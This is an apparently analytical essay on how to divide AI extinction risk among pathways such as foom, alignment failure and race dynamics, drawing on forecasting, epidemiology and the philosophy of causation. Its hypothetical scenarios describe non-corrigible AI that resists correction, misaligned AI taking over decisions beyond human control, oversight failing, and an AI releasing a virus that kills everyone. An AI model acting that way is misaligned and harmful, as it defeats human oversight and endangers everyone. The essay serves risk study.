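Alignment failure matters far more than the race here. That is a claim about the world which three separate shares could never express.

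### Why multiplying the shares goes wrong

The conditional questions are necessary because multiplying the three shares gives the wrong overlap. The probability of all three pathways together is 30% in the table, but multiplying gives 0.41 × 0.70 × 0.68, or about 19.5%. The probability of none of them is 13% in the table, but the same method gives 5.7%.

Multiplying shares is correct only if the pathways are independent, so that learning one was present doesn't change the probability of the others. The pathways in the table aren't independent, since alignment failure is present in 93% of the extinctions with a foom and 54% of those without. When pathways cluster like this, assuming independence underestimates how often all the pathways occur together and overstates how complete the list of pathways is.

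*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the safeguards all fail in exactly the same circumstances, it is one in ten. In this example, a wrong assumption about how the failures overlap can put the estimate off by a factor of a billion.

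Shares describe only the cases that end in extinction, and two pathways that are independent in general may not be independent among those cases. As a simple example, though not a realistic model of foom, suppose foom and alignment failure are independent, each has a 10% chance of happening, each is enough to kill everyone, and nothing else would. The probability of extinction is then 19%. Each pathway is present in about 53% of extinctions (10/19), but both are present in only about 5% (1/19). Multiplying the two shares would incorrectly give 28%.

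Suppose instead that a foom is harmless unless the AI has bad goals, and that bad goals are harmless unless there is a foom. Then every extinction involves both, and each has a share of 100%, even though the two occur as often as before. So a forecaster who believes that progress in AI research has no bearing on whether alignment succeeds still can't multiply the shares to find the overlap, because the overlap depends on how the pathways combine to kill people.

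Data on disease give some idea of how much the assumption matters. *Proportion of dementia in Australia explained by common modifiable risk factors* covers seven factors, including smoking, depression and obesity in midlife. Their separate shares add up to 78%, which would not look wrong because it is below 100%. Treating the factors as independent lowers the combined share to 57.0%, and allowing for the fact that people with one factor often have others lowers it to 48.4%.

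That last correction required survey data on which factors occur together in the same people. Without such data, researchers often assume the factors are independent. Plass and colleagues call this assumption pragmatic, but note that smoking and drinking occur together almost twice as often as they would if they were independent.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* derives something like a joint table from the shares of five risk factors for death from oesophageal cancer, which add up to 115.8%. It attributes 41.9% of the deaths to single factors, about 32.7% to combinations of two or more, and 25.4% to other causes. The shares alone can't determine this division, so the method adds six assumptions. The 25.4% is exactly the result of multiplying the five factors' complements (100% minus each share) as if the factors were independent.

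For AI extinction, there is no survey of past cases that could be used to correct the result. Forecasters can estimate the overlaps only from their own judgement about the conditional questions, and that judgement could be poor. It still seems better than assuming independence, which is also a judgement about the overlaps and in this case almost certainly wrong.

### Trees of questions

The conditional questions above form a tree. Each case goes one way or the other at each fork and ends up on exactly one branch, so the probabilities of the branches can be added without double counting. Several writers have used trees like this to estimate the total risk.

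*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with ways humanity could survive. Science might stall before AI becomes extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. These stories can overlap, since humanity could ban research that would have failed anyway.

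They avoid the overlap by asking how likely each story is if the earlier ones failed. They compare this to a castaway who could be rescued by either of two companies. If both send a boat and the castaway boards the first, people could argue about whether the second company also deserves credit. But for the chance of rescue, all that matters about the second boat is how likely it is to come if the first one doesn't.

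If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. With 10% chances it is about 66%, and with 90% chances it is 0.01%. ("Destruction" here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years.)

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but not the 6.25%. He argues that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, and that this kind of oversight fails if alignment has failed. He assumes that oversight with AI and oversight without it are equally likely to be what works, so he cuts the chance that oversight succeeds after alignment fails from 50% to 25%. This raises the probability of destruction to 9.375%.

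The exact figure doesn't deserve much weight. It rests on giving equal probabilities to possibilities one knows nothing about, a principle that Grossi himself calls controversial, and it depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Someone who really had 50% in mind for oversight *after alignment has failed* would also have already allowed for his point. But Grossi has identified the mistake people are most likely to make, which is to answer a conditional question with the number they would have given before hearing the condition. Using that number in the chain rule amounts to assuming independence.

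### Two branches to doom

A tree can also separate the ways of reaching a bad outcome. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first posted in 2025, ask four questions in turn:

- Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people? (probability $p_1$)
- If so, does AI take over the most important decisions, with no way for humans to interfere? ($p_2$)
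- If so, are its goals misaligned with the long-run flourishing of humanity? ($p_3$)
- If they are aligned at first, is the AI non-corrigible, so that it won't correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong? ($p_4$)

There are two routes to doom, which for them includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Either the AI is misaligned from the start, or it starts out aligned and can't be corrected later:

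$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

The factor $(1-p_3)$ keeps the two routes from overlapping. With all four probabilities at 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Without that factor, the second route would also contribute 12.5%, and the total would be 25%. The extra 6.25 percentage points would come from double-counting AIs that are both misaligned from the start and non-corrigible.

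Similar totals can come from quite different views of the pathways. In another of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios, transformative AI is certain to arrive, and the probabilities are 30% for takeover, 30% for misalignment and 50% for non-corrigibility. The total is 19.5%, almost the same as when every probability was 50%, but initial misalignment accounts for 46% of doom instead of 67%.

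The branches are easy to misread as shares of the kind in the joint table. With everything at 50%, the second branch makes up a third of doom, but non-corrigible AI may be present in more than a third of the cases, because that branch excludes AIs that are also misaligned. If half of the misaligned AIs are also non-corrigible, then non-corrigible AI is present in two thirds of the cases. The tree avoids double counting by including overlapping cases only under whichever question comes first. That is fine for computing a total, but it amounts to a ranking if someone uses the branches to assign blame.

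This tree has no separate question about race dynamics, although they influence several of the answers. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push companies into handing decisions over to AI, which raises $p_2$, and they think the race leaves too little time for alignment research, which raises $p_3$. The branches still don't overlap, because each course of events follows only one of them. Finding the share of race dynamics would require adding a question about the race and answering all the others twice, once with a race and once without.

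The tree also leaves out misuse and accidents, as they acknowledge, and assigns no existential risk to worlds without an AI takeover. It therefore has no branch for a terrorist who uses an AI-designed virus. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to divide up the whole risk, though their aim was to work out how much society should pay to avoid an AI takeover that goes badly.

### Keeping track of what is left over

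Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, take more care to leave nothing out. They count three permanent outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that can't be reversed, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Calling the occurrence of at least one of these $E$, they split its probability according to whether AI first brings about a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, $C$:

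$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

Here $Q$ is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. The second term covers cases without such a catastrophe, such as people gradually and permanently losing control of their institutions. A forecaster may set this term to zero but has to say so.

Misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition can each contribute to either term. Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly don't assume that these pathways are independent or mutually exclusive, and they don't need to, because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. But the formula can't rank the pathways, because it separates outcomes only by whether there was a catastrophe, and a race could occur in either case.

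They also decline to put numbers on any of it. The formula is true by definition, so it can't provide evidence about the values of its terms. They write that estimating the probability of catastrophe from the pathways would take an explicit model of how the pathways overlap and depend on each other, which they don't have.

One of their warnings applies directly to shares. A policy that mainly prevents catastrophes people could have recovered from will lower $Q$, because the remaining ones are worse on average, even though the policy has made everyone safer. Similarly, a pathway's share can rise when its probability hasn't changed. In the illustrative joint table, the total extinction risk is 10%. Suppose a treaty prevents all the extinctions in which race dynamics were the only one of the three pathways present. The total falls to 8.6%. The probability of extinction with alignment failure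 stays at 7.0%, but alignment failure's share rises from 70% to 81%.

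## What it means for one pathway to be the main one

In the illustrative joint table, 52% of extinctions involve both alignment failure and race dynamics. The table can't show which of the two was the main pathway in those cases, because that depends on what "main" means. It could mean at least six things:

- the but-for cause, a factor without which the extinction would not have happened
- the first cause in the chain of events that led to the deaths
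- the last cause before the deaths
- the factor that raised the probability of extinction most
- the abnormal factor, which departed from what usually happens or from what people are supposed to do
- the factor easiest to have changed, so that people would have survived

Three invented cases show how far these meanings come apart.

In the first case, a lab is about to release a system when it learns that a rival is two months behind, so it skips six weeks of safety tests. The tests would have revealed that the system has goals nobody intended, and the lab would have held it back. Without them, the lab releases the system, and it kills everyone.

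In the case of the twin systems, one lab releases a system in March under a government licence, and another releases one in May without the required licence. Both systems are misaligned. On the same day in August, each system releases a virus that would have killed everyone on its own.

The overtaken decline is a slower story. Companies and states have spent decades handing their work over to obedient machines, and people are on course to die out around 2070. In 2045 an unrelated AI improves itself within weeks, takes over and kills everyone. (In reality the decline would probably make a takeover easier, but suppose it made no difference here.)

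| Meaning of "main" | Skipped tests | Twin systems | Overtaken decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Both the race and the alignment failure | Neither system | Neither |
| First cause in the chain | Race | March system | Fast takeover |
| Last cause before the deaths | Alignment failure | Tie | Fast takeover |
| Raised the probability most | Alignment failure, narrowly | Neither | Neither |
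| Abnormal factor | Depends on the norm | May system | Fast takeover |
| Easiest to have changed | Race | Neither alone | Neither alone |

Only one row of the table, the first cause in the chain, gives a single main pathway in all three cases without further assumptions. Even that result depends on where the chain starts, because the race in the first case had causes of its own, such as investors who expected the winner to take the whole market.

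### Knowing every cause without knowing "the" cause

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *A System of Logic* that the cause of a phenomenon is all of its conditions together. He thought it was arbitrary to call one condition the cause and the rest background. On his view, the cause of extinction in the case of the skipped tests is the combination of the race, the alignment failure, the missing tests, the virus and every other necessary condition.

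Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) gave a more exact account of what people do when they pick out one condition. Suppose experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. It could not have started the fire alone, since there also had to be something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. The house could also have caught fire without a short circuit, for example if someone had knocked over an oil stove. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

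The race and the alignment failure are both INUS conditions of the extinction that followed the skipped tests. Each was insufficient alone, but the other conditions would not have been enough without it. Mackie's analysis gives no basis for choosing between them, and he did not think it had to. He wrote that ordinary talk about causes doesn't require a result to have just one.

More information could not settle which pathway is the main one. Smith (2001), in *A Disease by any other Name*, explains why with a distinction from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Causal connection is the problem of finding out which factors contributed to an outcome, and causal selection is the problem of deciding which of those factors to give as the explanation. Smith imagines an alien doctor who can trace a patient's cancer down to the last subatomic particle. Asked what caused the cancer, the alien might point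 to the entire diagram of causes, and the patient would still want to know which part to blame. Similarly, two forecasters who had a complete record of how an AI extinction happened could still disagree about whether to call it a race or an alignment failure.

Part of their disagreement may be about what they are comparing the extinction with. Mackie called the range of cases under comparison the causal field. Someone who asks why a man developed skin cancer may want to know why he has it now when he didn't before, and his exposure to radiation may be the answer. Someone else may want to know why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Radiation doesn't explain that difference, since all the men were exposed.

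The same thing happens with the skipped tests. If the question is why this lab's system killed everyone when other racing labs' systems didn't, the race can't be the answer, because all of those labs were racing, but the alignment failure might be. If the question is why the lab released this system when it had held back earlier ones, the answer is more likely to be the race. Forecasters who are asked only for the "main" pathway aren't told which comparison to make, so they will make different ones.

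### How much difference a factor made

Historians also argue about main causes, for example whether barbarian invasions or internal decay did more to bring down Rome. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, offers a definition of what such arguments are about. The strength of a cause is the level of the effect with the cause, minus the level it would have had with some alternative, while everything else stays the same:

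$$\text{strength of } C = E(C_1 \text{ and } W) - E(C_0 \text{ and } W)$$

Here $C_1$ is the cause as it actually was, $C_0$ is the alternative, and $W$ is the background. For an event that either happens or doesn't, $E$ is its probability. Ord's measure of a risk factor is a special case in which $C_0$ is the factor at its minimum.

Suppose that on the day the lab decided to skip the tests, the chance of extinction was 20%. Without the race, the lab would have tested the system, and the chance would have been 4%. With the race but a system that had sound goals, it would have been 1%. So the race raised the probability by 16 percentage points and the alignment failure raised it by 19. These add up to 35 points, more than the total risk of 20%, because most of the risk required both factors. Each factor was responsible for most of the risk, and Northcott points out that this can be true of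 several causes at once.

Alignment failure's narrow lead over the race also depends on the alternative it is compared with. A system with perfectly sound goals may not be a realistic alternative. If the alternative is a system with the minor faults of earlier models, such as flattery and occasional lies, the chance of extinction might have been 8%. Alignment failure would then have added only 12 percentage points, which puts the race ahead.

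Northcott doesn't think this makes the strength of a cause arbitrary. He compares it to relative velocity, which has an objective value once we specify what the motion is relative to. That seems right, so a question about the biggest contributor could have a correct answer if the question writer specified the alternative for every pathway. Finding that answer would also require estimating how likely extinction was in worlds that never existed. Such estimates are difficult for Rome and would be at least as difficult here.

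This measure gives no extra weight to causes further back in the chain. Northcott argues that underlying causes need not matter more than immediate ones, although people often feel that the race must be more important than the alignment failure because it is the deeper cause.

### Broken norms and easy fixes

Lewis called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and refused to theorise about how people do it. More recent experiments suggest there is a pattern to it. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews experiments on two kinds of abnormality, rarity and rule-breaking. In one scenario, a secretary's desk has pens that administrative staff may take and professors may not. One of each takes a pen, leaving the secretary with none to write down an important message. The two actions contributed equally, but people agree more strongly that the professor caused the problem.

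This doesn't settle what was to blame for the skipped tests, because the two kinds of abnormality can suggest different causes. If most labs race but their systems rarely turn out to have dangerous goals, the alignment failure is the rare event. But if labs are supposed to finish their tests, the race seems to be the cause, because it made the lab break that rule. And if every lab has stopped testing, skipping tests is no longer unusual, so people may leave the race out of the explanation when it is most damaging.

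The pattern also reverses when either factor alone would have been enough, and people then tend to choose the *normal* one. Of the twin systems, the May system is abnormal because it had no licence, but the experiments suggest that many people would name the licensed March system as the cause. A judge whose rule is to pick the abnormal factor could therefore disagree with people who rely on intuition.

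Woodward argues that selecting causes this way is often useful, and one reason he considers is that it can show people where to intervene. That is close to the last of the six meanings, the factor that would have been easiest to change. In the skipped tests example, that factor seems to be the race, since the lab could have waited six weeks, while nobody may have known how to give the system better goals.

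Smith raises a problem with this criterion in medicine. Suppose we call a disease genetic if changing genes is the best way to control it, and suppose cystic fibrosis patients could one day choose between gene therapy and a cheap inhaler. The disease would then be genetic only for patients who prefer the therapy, which is absurd. Extinction raises a similar problem. The lab's managers could have run the tests, a government could have restrained both companies, and a researcher could perhaps have found a better training method. The easiest change is different for each of them, so each would name a different main pathway for the same event.

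One reply is that people ask about pathways in order to decide what to do, so the answer should depend on who is asking. That supports asking which change would help most, but it is a poor reason to put "main pathway" on a survey. Respondents don't know whose options to consider, and a cheaper safety test invented next year could change the answer without changing how extinction would happen.

### When either system would have been enough

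If the March system had never existed, the May system would have killed everyone, and vice versa. So neither is a but-for cause of the extinction, even though the two systems caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mackie's example is a barn full of straw that lightning strikes just as a tramp throws in a lit cigarette. He thought that people would hesitate to call either one the cause, that the ordinary concept of a cause is unclear in such cases, and that we are free to add a rule that counts both as causes.

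Yet alignment failure, as a category, is a but-for cause here, since people would have survived if neither system had been misaligned. Mackie describes a cricket match with the same structure. An injured wicket-keeper can't bat, and his substitute drops an important catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury led to both, so it certainly caused the defeat. It can therefore be clear which pathway was responsible even when it isn't clear which organisation was. Broad categories are less likely to involve overdetermination, though they overlap with one another more.

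People who work at AI companies sometimes say that if they didn't build a dangerous system, someone else would. Suppose the lab had not skipped its tests, and the rival would have released an equally deadly system two months later. The lab's haste is then no longer a but-for cause of extinction. Mackie considers two gang members who commit a crime that their boss would otherwise have sent others to commit. In his view, and probably in most people's, they still caused the crime. By the same reasoning, the lab still caused the extinction, even if stopping that lab alone would have given people only two more months.

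### When a fast catastrophe overtakes a slow one

The but-for test also fails for the overtaken decline, but in a different way. People would have died out by about 2070 without the takeover in 2045, and the takeover would have killed them in 2045 even without the decline. Neither is therefore a but-for cause of human extinction, yet few people would hesitate to say that the takeover killed everyone. This is preemption, in which one cause takes effect before a backup cause can.

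David Lewis tried for almost thirty years to make a but-for theory give the right answer in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), which Peter Menzies wrote and Helen Beebee later revised, traces his attempts. In his 1973 theory, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain would not have happened without the one before it.

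This works if the takeover destroys the backup before anyone dies. Suppose the AI seizes every company and government in June and kills everyone in July. The decline stops by the end of June because the institutions it was happening in are gone. The deaths then depend on the AI's control of the world, which depends on the takeover, while no such chain connects the decline to the deaths.

It fails if the decline is still going on when the virus kills everyone. At every step before the last death, people would still have died out eventually without the takeover. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's passes through the air where the bottle had been. The shattering never depends on Suzy's rock, because Billy's would have broken the bottle without it.

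One repair is to treat extinction in 2045 and extinction in 2070 as different events, which makes the takeover a but-for cause of the extinction in 2045. Lewis rejected a general policy of this kind because it counts far too many things as causes. If poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of death. Likewise, a chip shortage that delayed the takeover by a week would count as a cause of human extinction.

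Forecasters can use a milder version of this repair because their questions usually have a deadline. If the question is about extinction before 2050, the takeover is a but-for cause and the decline is not. The chip shortage isn't one either, since a week makes no difference to whether people are alive in 2050. The deadline also affects the probabilities, because the takeover may have raised the chance of extinction before 2050 from almost zero to almost one, even though it did not raise the chance that people would ever die out.

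In 2000 Lewis proposed asking how small changes in each candidate cause would change the effect. If the takeover had happened a day earlier or with a different virus, the deaths would have been different, while a slightly different decline would not have changed them. This gives the right answer, but critics pointed out that a much earlier throw by Billy would also have changed how the bottle broke, so the theory has to specify how small the changes must be.

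Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took another approach, and several philosophers have treated late preemption in roughly the same way. They describe the situation with variables and equations, hold fixed what actually happened outside the process under test, and then ask the but-for question. Testing the takeover means holding fixed that the decline did not in fact kill everyone. People would then not have died out without the takeover, so the takeover is a cause. Testing the decline means holding fixed that the takeover killed everyone. People would then be extinct even without the decline, so the decline is not a cause.

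The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's weaker version of the test allows the surroundings to differ from what they actually were. It counts both twin systems as causes, because the March system would have been necessary if the May system hadn't existed. These repairs remain controversial. Andreas and Guenther (2022) object that the strategy that solves overdetermination and preemption gives the wrong results in some other cases, including when an event only changes which route leads to the same outcome.

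Still, forecasters don't need a complete theory of causation to classify the overtaken decline. Woodward reports unpublished experiments with simulated collisions in which people gave the preempting cause the highest possible rating and the preempted one zero, however common each kind of event was. He concludes that this isn't causal selection. People choosing between the race and the alignment failure are ranking two causes, whereas the decline in 2045 is not a cause of the extinction. People can reasonably disagree about the skipped tests, but someone who blames the decline has probably got the facts wrong.

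### The argument that there must be a main cause

A question that demands one answer assumes that each extinction has one main pathway. The argument for this assumption might go as follows:

1. Every extinction has causes.
2. A single scale measures how important each cause was.
3. One cause always comes top of that scale.
4. The top cause belongs to exactly one pathway.
5. Therefore every extinction has exactly one main pathway.

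Premise 1 is safe. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis says the only question about the causal histories of events is "whether they are infinite or merely enormous".

Premise 2 is false as stated, because the six meanings are six different scales or tests, and they give conflicting results. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, goes further and objects to the word "the" in "the causal relation", because he doubts that any single relation deserves that name.

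A defender of the argument can reply that the question writer only has to pick one scale. Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* proposes a principled one, which trades off how abstract an explanation is against how stable it is. If that proposal or another succeeds, question writers could adopt it as a definition, but it wouldn't show that forecasters who had already answered a vaguer question all meant the same thing.

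Premise 3 then has to hold for the chosen scale. The but-for test identifies two main causes in the skipped-tests case and none in the twin-systems case. Measuring how much each factor raised the probability of extinction doesn't remove the ties, because if extinction required both the race and the alignment failure, they would score the same. Choosing the last cause usually works better, but it can't separate the twin systems because they act on the same day.

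Premise 4 is easy to overlook. A cause is a particular event, while a pathway is a description that an event can fit. The takeover of 2045 was a single event, but it was both a foom, because the AI improved itself within weeks, and an alignment failure, because nobody intended its goals. People who agree that it was the main cause can still disagree about which pathway it belongs to.

Philosophers discuss a smaller version of this problem, in which Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if she would otherwise have left the shop with nothing, but not if she would otherwise have paid for the same cake. Her illness is explained by her acquiring a coconut cake, not by her stealing it, even though the two seem to be the same event. To find out whether the AI's speed or its goals mattered in 2045, we likewise have to compare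 it with a slow AI that had bad goals and with a fast one that had good goals. If people would have survived both, then both descriptions matter, and the comparison still doesn't show which is the main one.

So the conclusion follows only if someone specifies a scale, a rule for ties and a rule for events that fit several categories. Manifold's instruction to choose whichever reason seems most decisive includes none of these.

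### But-for shares can exceed 100%

A question writer could ask how often each pathway was a but-for cause, instead of asking which one was the main pathway. Suppose the race was needed in 40% of extinctions and alignment failure in 65%. These add up to 105% because some extinctions needed both.

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced a model that explains why. He treated each way of getting a disease as a complete set of component causes, which teachers often draw as slices of a pie. The disease occurs when all the slices of any one pie are in place. In phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can damage the brain, the slices include a faulty gene and a diet containing the amino acid phenylalanine. Removing either prevents the damage, so each accounts for practically 100% of it.

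For AI, 100 extinctions might divide like this:

| What was needed | Extinctions |
|---|---|
| Both the race and the alignment failure | 25 |
| The race but not the alignment failure | 15 |
| The alignment failure but not the race | 40 |
| Neither | 20 |

The race was needed in 25 + 15 = 40 cases and the alignment failure in 25 + 40 = 65. Preventing every race would have saved 40 of these worlds and preventing every alignment failure would have saved 65, but preventing both would have saved 80 and not 105, because 25 of them need saving only once. (This assumes that a world saved from one extinction doesn't suffer another, and that no world in the last row needed one or the other.)

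The sum has no upper limit. If all 100 extinctions also required cheap computer chips and a public that didn't object, those two factors would add another 200%. A low sum doesn't mean that the list is incomplete, either. If every extinction resembled the twin systems, each organisation's but-for share would be zero.

These shares also differ from those in the joint table, which measure how often a pathway is present. A race could be present in 68% of extinctions but necessary in only 40%, if in the other 28% the lab would have released the same system without a rival. Survey designers should therefore expect different numbers from the same person depending on whether they ask if a pathway was "involved" or "necessary".

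### How death certificates choose one cause

Doctors and statisticians have a convention for classifying deaths with overlapping causes. The World Health Organization defines the underlying cause of death as the disease or injury that started the train of events leading directly to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced the fatal injury. National statistics count each death once, under this cause.

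The standard death certificate has two parts. In the first, the doctor writes the condition that led directly to death, then the condition that led to that one, and so on back to the start. The second part is for other conditions that contributed but weren't in the chain. If diabetes narrowed someone's arteries and the narrowed arteries led to a fatal heart attack, diabetes is normally the underlying cause. Coding rules cover certificates where the doctor's chain doesn't make sense.

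Of the six meanings, the WHO's choice is closest to the first cause in the chain. Its reason is practical, since preventing whatever started the chain prevents everything after it. The choice doesn't imply that diabetes mattered more than the narrowed arteries or would have been easier to treat.

The convention greatly affects the numbers. In the United States in 2021, diabetes was the underlying cause of about 103,000 deaths but appeared on about 399,000 death certificates, according to the American Diabetes Association. Counting only underlying causes therefore misses about three quarters of the deaths for which a doctor listed diabetes. Neither figure is the number of deaths that would not have happened without diabetes, which death certificates don't record.

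A death certificate for the extinction that followed the skipped tests might list four causes, each due to the next: a virus, a misaligned system, a release without tests, and a race. Race dynamics would be the underlying cause. Alignment failure would be an intermediate cause, so it could appear on most of the certificates and still very rarely be counted as the underlying cause.

But the race would be the underlying cause only because the certificate allows it as an entry. Doctors don't continue the chain from lung cancer to smoking to a tobacco company's rivalry with its competitors, because the classification covers only diseases, injuries and the circumstances of injuries. If a list of AI pathways included only properties of the system, the underlying cause of the same extinction would be alignment failure. Doctors have an agreed list, a standard form, rules for difficult cases and experience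 from many millions of deaths. Forecasters would have to agree on the list and the rules beforehand, for an event that can happen only once.

### Removing one cause raises the count of another

Even a perfect count of main causes wouldn't show how many extinctions a policy could prevent. If doctors could cure all heart disease, deaths from cancer would rise, because many of those saved would live long enough to develop it. Statisticians call these causes competing risks, since whichever comes first prevents the others from being counted.

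The overtaken decline has the same structure. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, a fast takeover would cause extinction in 30 and a slow decline would cause it in 50. Both would happen in 15 of these futures, with the takeover always coming first. The takeover therefore causes 30 extinctions and the decline causes 35, while people survive in the remaining 35 futures. The takeover accounts for 46% of the 65 extinctions and the decline for 54%.

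Now suppose a treaty makes fast takeovers impossible and changes nothing else. In the 15 futures where the takeover used to come first, the decline now causes extinction instead, so its count rises from 35 to 50 although it has become no more dangerous. The treaty prevents 30 takeovers but saves people in only 15 of those futures, which brings the number of futures where people survive to 50.

This could have been predicted from the but-for shares. The takeover was needed in only 15 of the 65 extinctions, or 23%, because the decline would have caused extinction anyway in the other 15 cases where the takeover came first. The decline was needed in all 35 of the extinctions it caused, or 54%. The two shares add up to 77%. In the remaining 23% of extinctions, preventing either catastrophe alone would have left people to die of the other.

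A deadline changes the result again. If every takeover would come before 2050 and the decline would always finish after it, the treaty prevents all 30 of the extinctions that would otherwise happen by 2050. Someone who cares only about the next few decades could reasonably value the treaty twice as highly as someone who cares whether humanity survives at all.

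## Rules that count an overlapping case under the first category it fits

A question writer who wants a single main pathway can avoid many arguments about causes by ranking the pathways in advance. Under this priority rule, a case that fits several categories counts only under the highest-ranked one. If foom ranks first, every extinction that involves a foom counts as foom, whatever else went wrong.

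In the illustrative joint table, foom was present in 41% of extinctions, alignment failure in 70%, race dynamics in 68%, and none of the three in 13%. Suppose a question ranks foom first, alignment failure second and race dynamics third. Foom keeps its full 41%. Alignment failure gets only the cases without a foom, which are the 22% that also had a race and the 10% that didn't. Race dynamics gets the 14% of cases in which it was the only one of the three:

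$$P(F)=41\%,\qquad P(A \text{ and not } F)=32\%,\qquad P(R \text{ and not } F \text{ and not } A)=14\%$$

The other five orders give different results from the same table.

| Order | Foom | Alignment failure | Race dynamics | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foom, alignment failure, race | 41% | 32% | 14% | 13% |
| Foom, race, alignment failure | 41% | 10% | 36% | 13% |
| Alignment failure, foom, race | 3% | 70% | 14% | 13% |
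| Alignment failure, race, foom | 1% | 70% | 16% | 13% |
| Race, foom, alignment failure | 9% | 10% | 68% | 13% |
| Race, alignment failure, foom | 1% | 18% | 68% | 13% |

Foom ranges from 1% to 41%, alignment failure from 10% to 70% and race dynamics from 14% to 68%, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. A pathway's share is highest when it ranks first, because it then includes every case in which the pathway was present, and lowest when it ranks last, because it then includes only the cases in which the pathway was alone.

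In all six rows, the pathway listed first gets the largest number. This wouldn't happen if that pathway were rare. But when several pathways are common and usually occur together, the question writer can determine which one gets the largest number by choosing the order.

### Different beliefs that give the same answers

A priority rule can also hide disagreement. Suppose a second forecaster accepts the joint table except for thinking that every extinction with both a foom and an alignment failure would also involve a race. This moves the 8% of cases with only foom and alignment failure into the row with all three pathways. The share of extinctions involving a race rises from 68% to 76%.

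The two forecasters still give identical answers when foom is ranked first, because all of those cases count as foom either way. The same is true when alignment failure is ranked first. Their disagreement would show only in the two orders that start with race dynamics.

The hidden disagreement could be much larger than 8 points. A reader who sees the answers 41%, 32%, 14% and 13% can infer only that a race was present in 14% to 87% of extinctions. The share is 14% if none of the cases counted under foom or alignment failure involved a race, and 87% if all of them did.

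Comparisons over time are unreliable for a similar reason. Suppose a forecaster reads that AI is speeding up AI research, and decides that half of the 22% of extinctions with an alignment failure and a race but no foom would also involve a foom. If the rule lists foom first and alignment failure second, foom rises from 41% to 52% and alignment failure falls from 32% to 21%. Someone comparing this year's answers with last year's might conclude that alignment research was making progress, even though the forecaster still thinks alignment failure is present in 70% of extinctions.

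A vague definition affects the results most when it belongs to the category ranked first. Suppose a foom must take no more than six months, which would exclude the nine months in *AI 2027*, and that this limit disqualifies 20 of the 30 percentage points in the row with all three pathways. If foom ranks first, its share drops from 41% to 21% and alignment failure's rises from 32% to 52%, so a dispute about the speed of research changes which pathway has the largest share. The limit changes none of the shares if alignment failure ranks first.

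Most of this information is missing because the question uses only one order. Answers under three orders, with each pathway first, second and third once, would be enough to reconstruct the whole joint table. For example, alignment failure gets 70% when it ranks first and 32% when it ranks second, after foom, so the two pathways overlap in 38% of extinctions. But a forecaster willing to answer the same question three times could fill in the table directly with about the same effort.

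### Critch and Tsimerman's ranking of who meant to kill

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, apply a priority rule to the ways AI could lead to omnicide, which means the killing of all or almost all humans. They wrote it for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?", and they classify their answers by who, if anyone, would be primarily responsible. Their categories, in order, are:

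1. unintentional omnicide
2. intentional omnicide by states
3. intentional omnicide by institutions, such as companies
4. intentional omnicide by individuals
5. intentional omnicide by AI

They say that every omnicide fits at least one of these categories, and they make the categories exclusive by assigning each event to the first one it fits. The first category's position hardly matters, because an event without any intent to kill can't fit the other four. But the order of the four intentional categories matters, since a state, a company and an AI could all intend to kill people during the same catastrophe.

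A second rule extends the meaning of "intentional". If someone intends to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result, Critch and Tsimerman classify the whole event as intentional. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which the deaths of bystanders killed during a murder also count as murder. In their story about states, countries program their drone fleets to attack whenever an enemy crosses a red line, each automated counterattack crosses another red line, and the resulting war kills almost everyone. The event counts as intentional omnicide by states, even though no government wanted that outcome.

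Together, the two rules can move a killing by AI into the category for states. In *AI 2027*, the AI releases its biological weapons in 2030, after a peace deal. No government is trying to kill anyone by then, so the event counts under AI. If the same AI released the same weapons in 2028, during a war between the United States and China, two governments would also intend to kill people. States rank above AI, so on a natural reading the omnicide would count under states.

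A defender of the classification could object that the deaths have to *result* from the states' intent to kill. On this reading, the event belongs under AI if the AI would have released its weapons in peacetime as well, and under states if the war gave the AI control of the laboratories. This seems sensible, but it still requires answering the but-for question, because the ranking applies only after someone has decided which categories the event fits.

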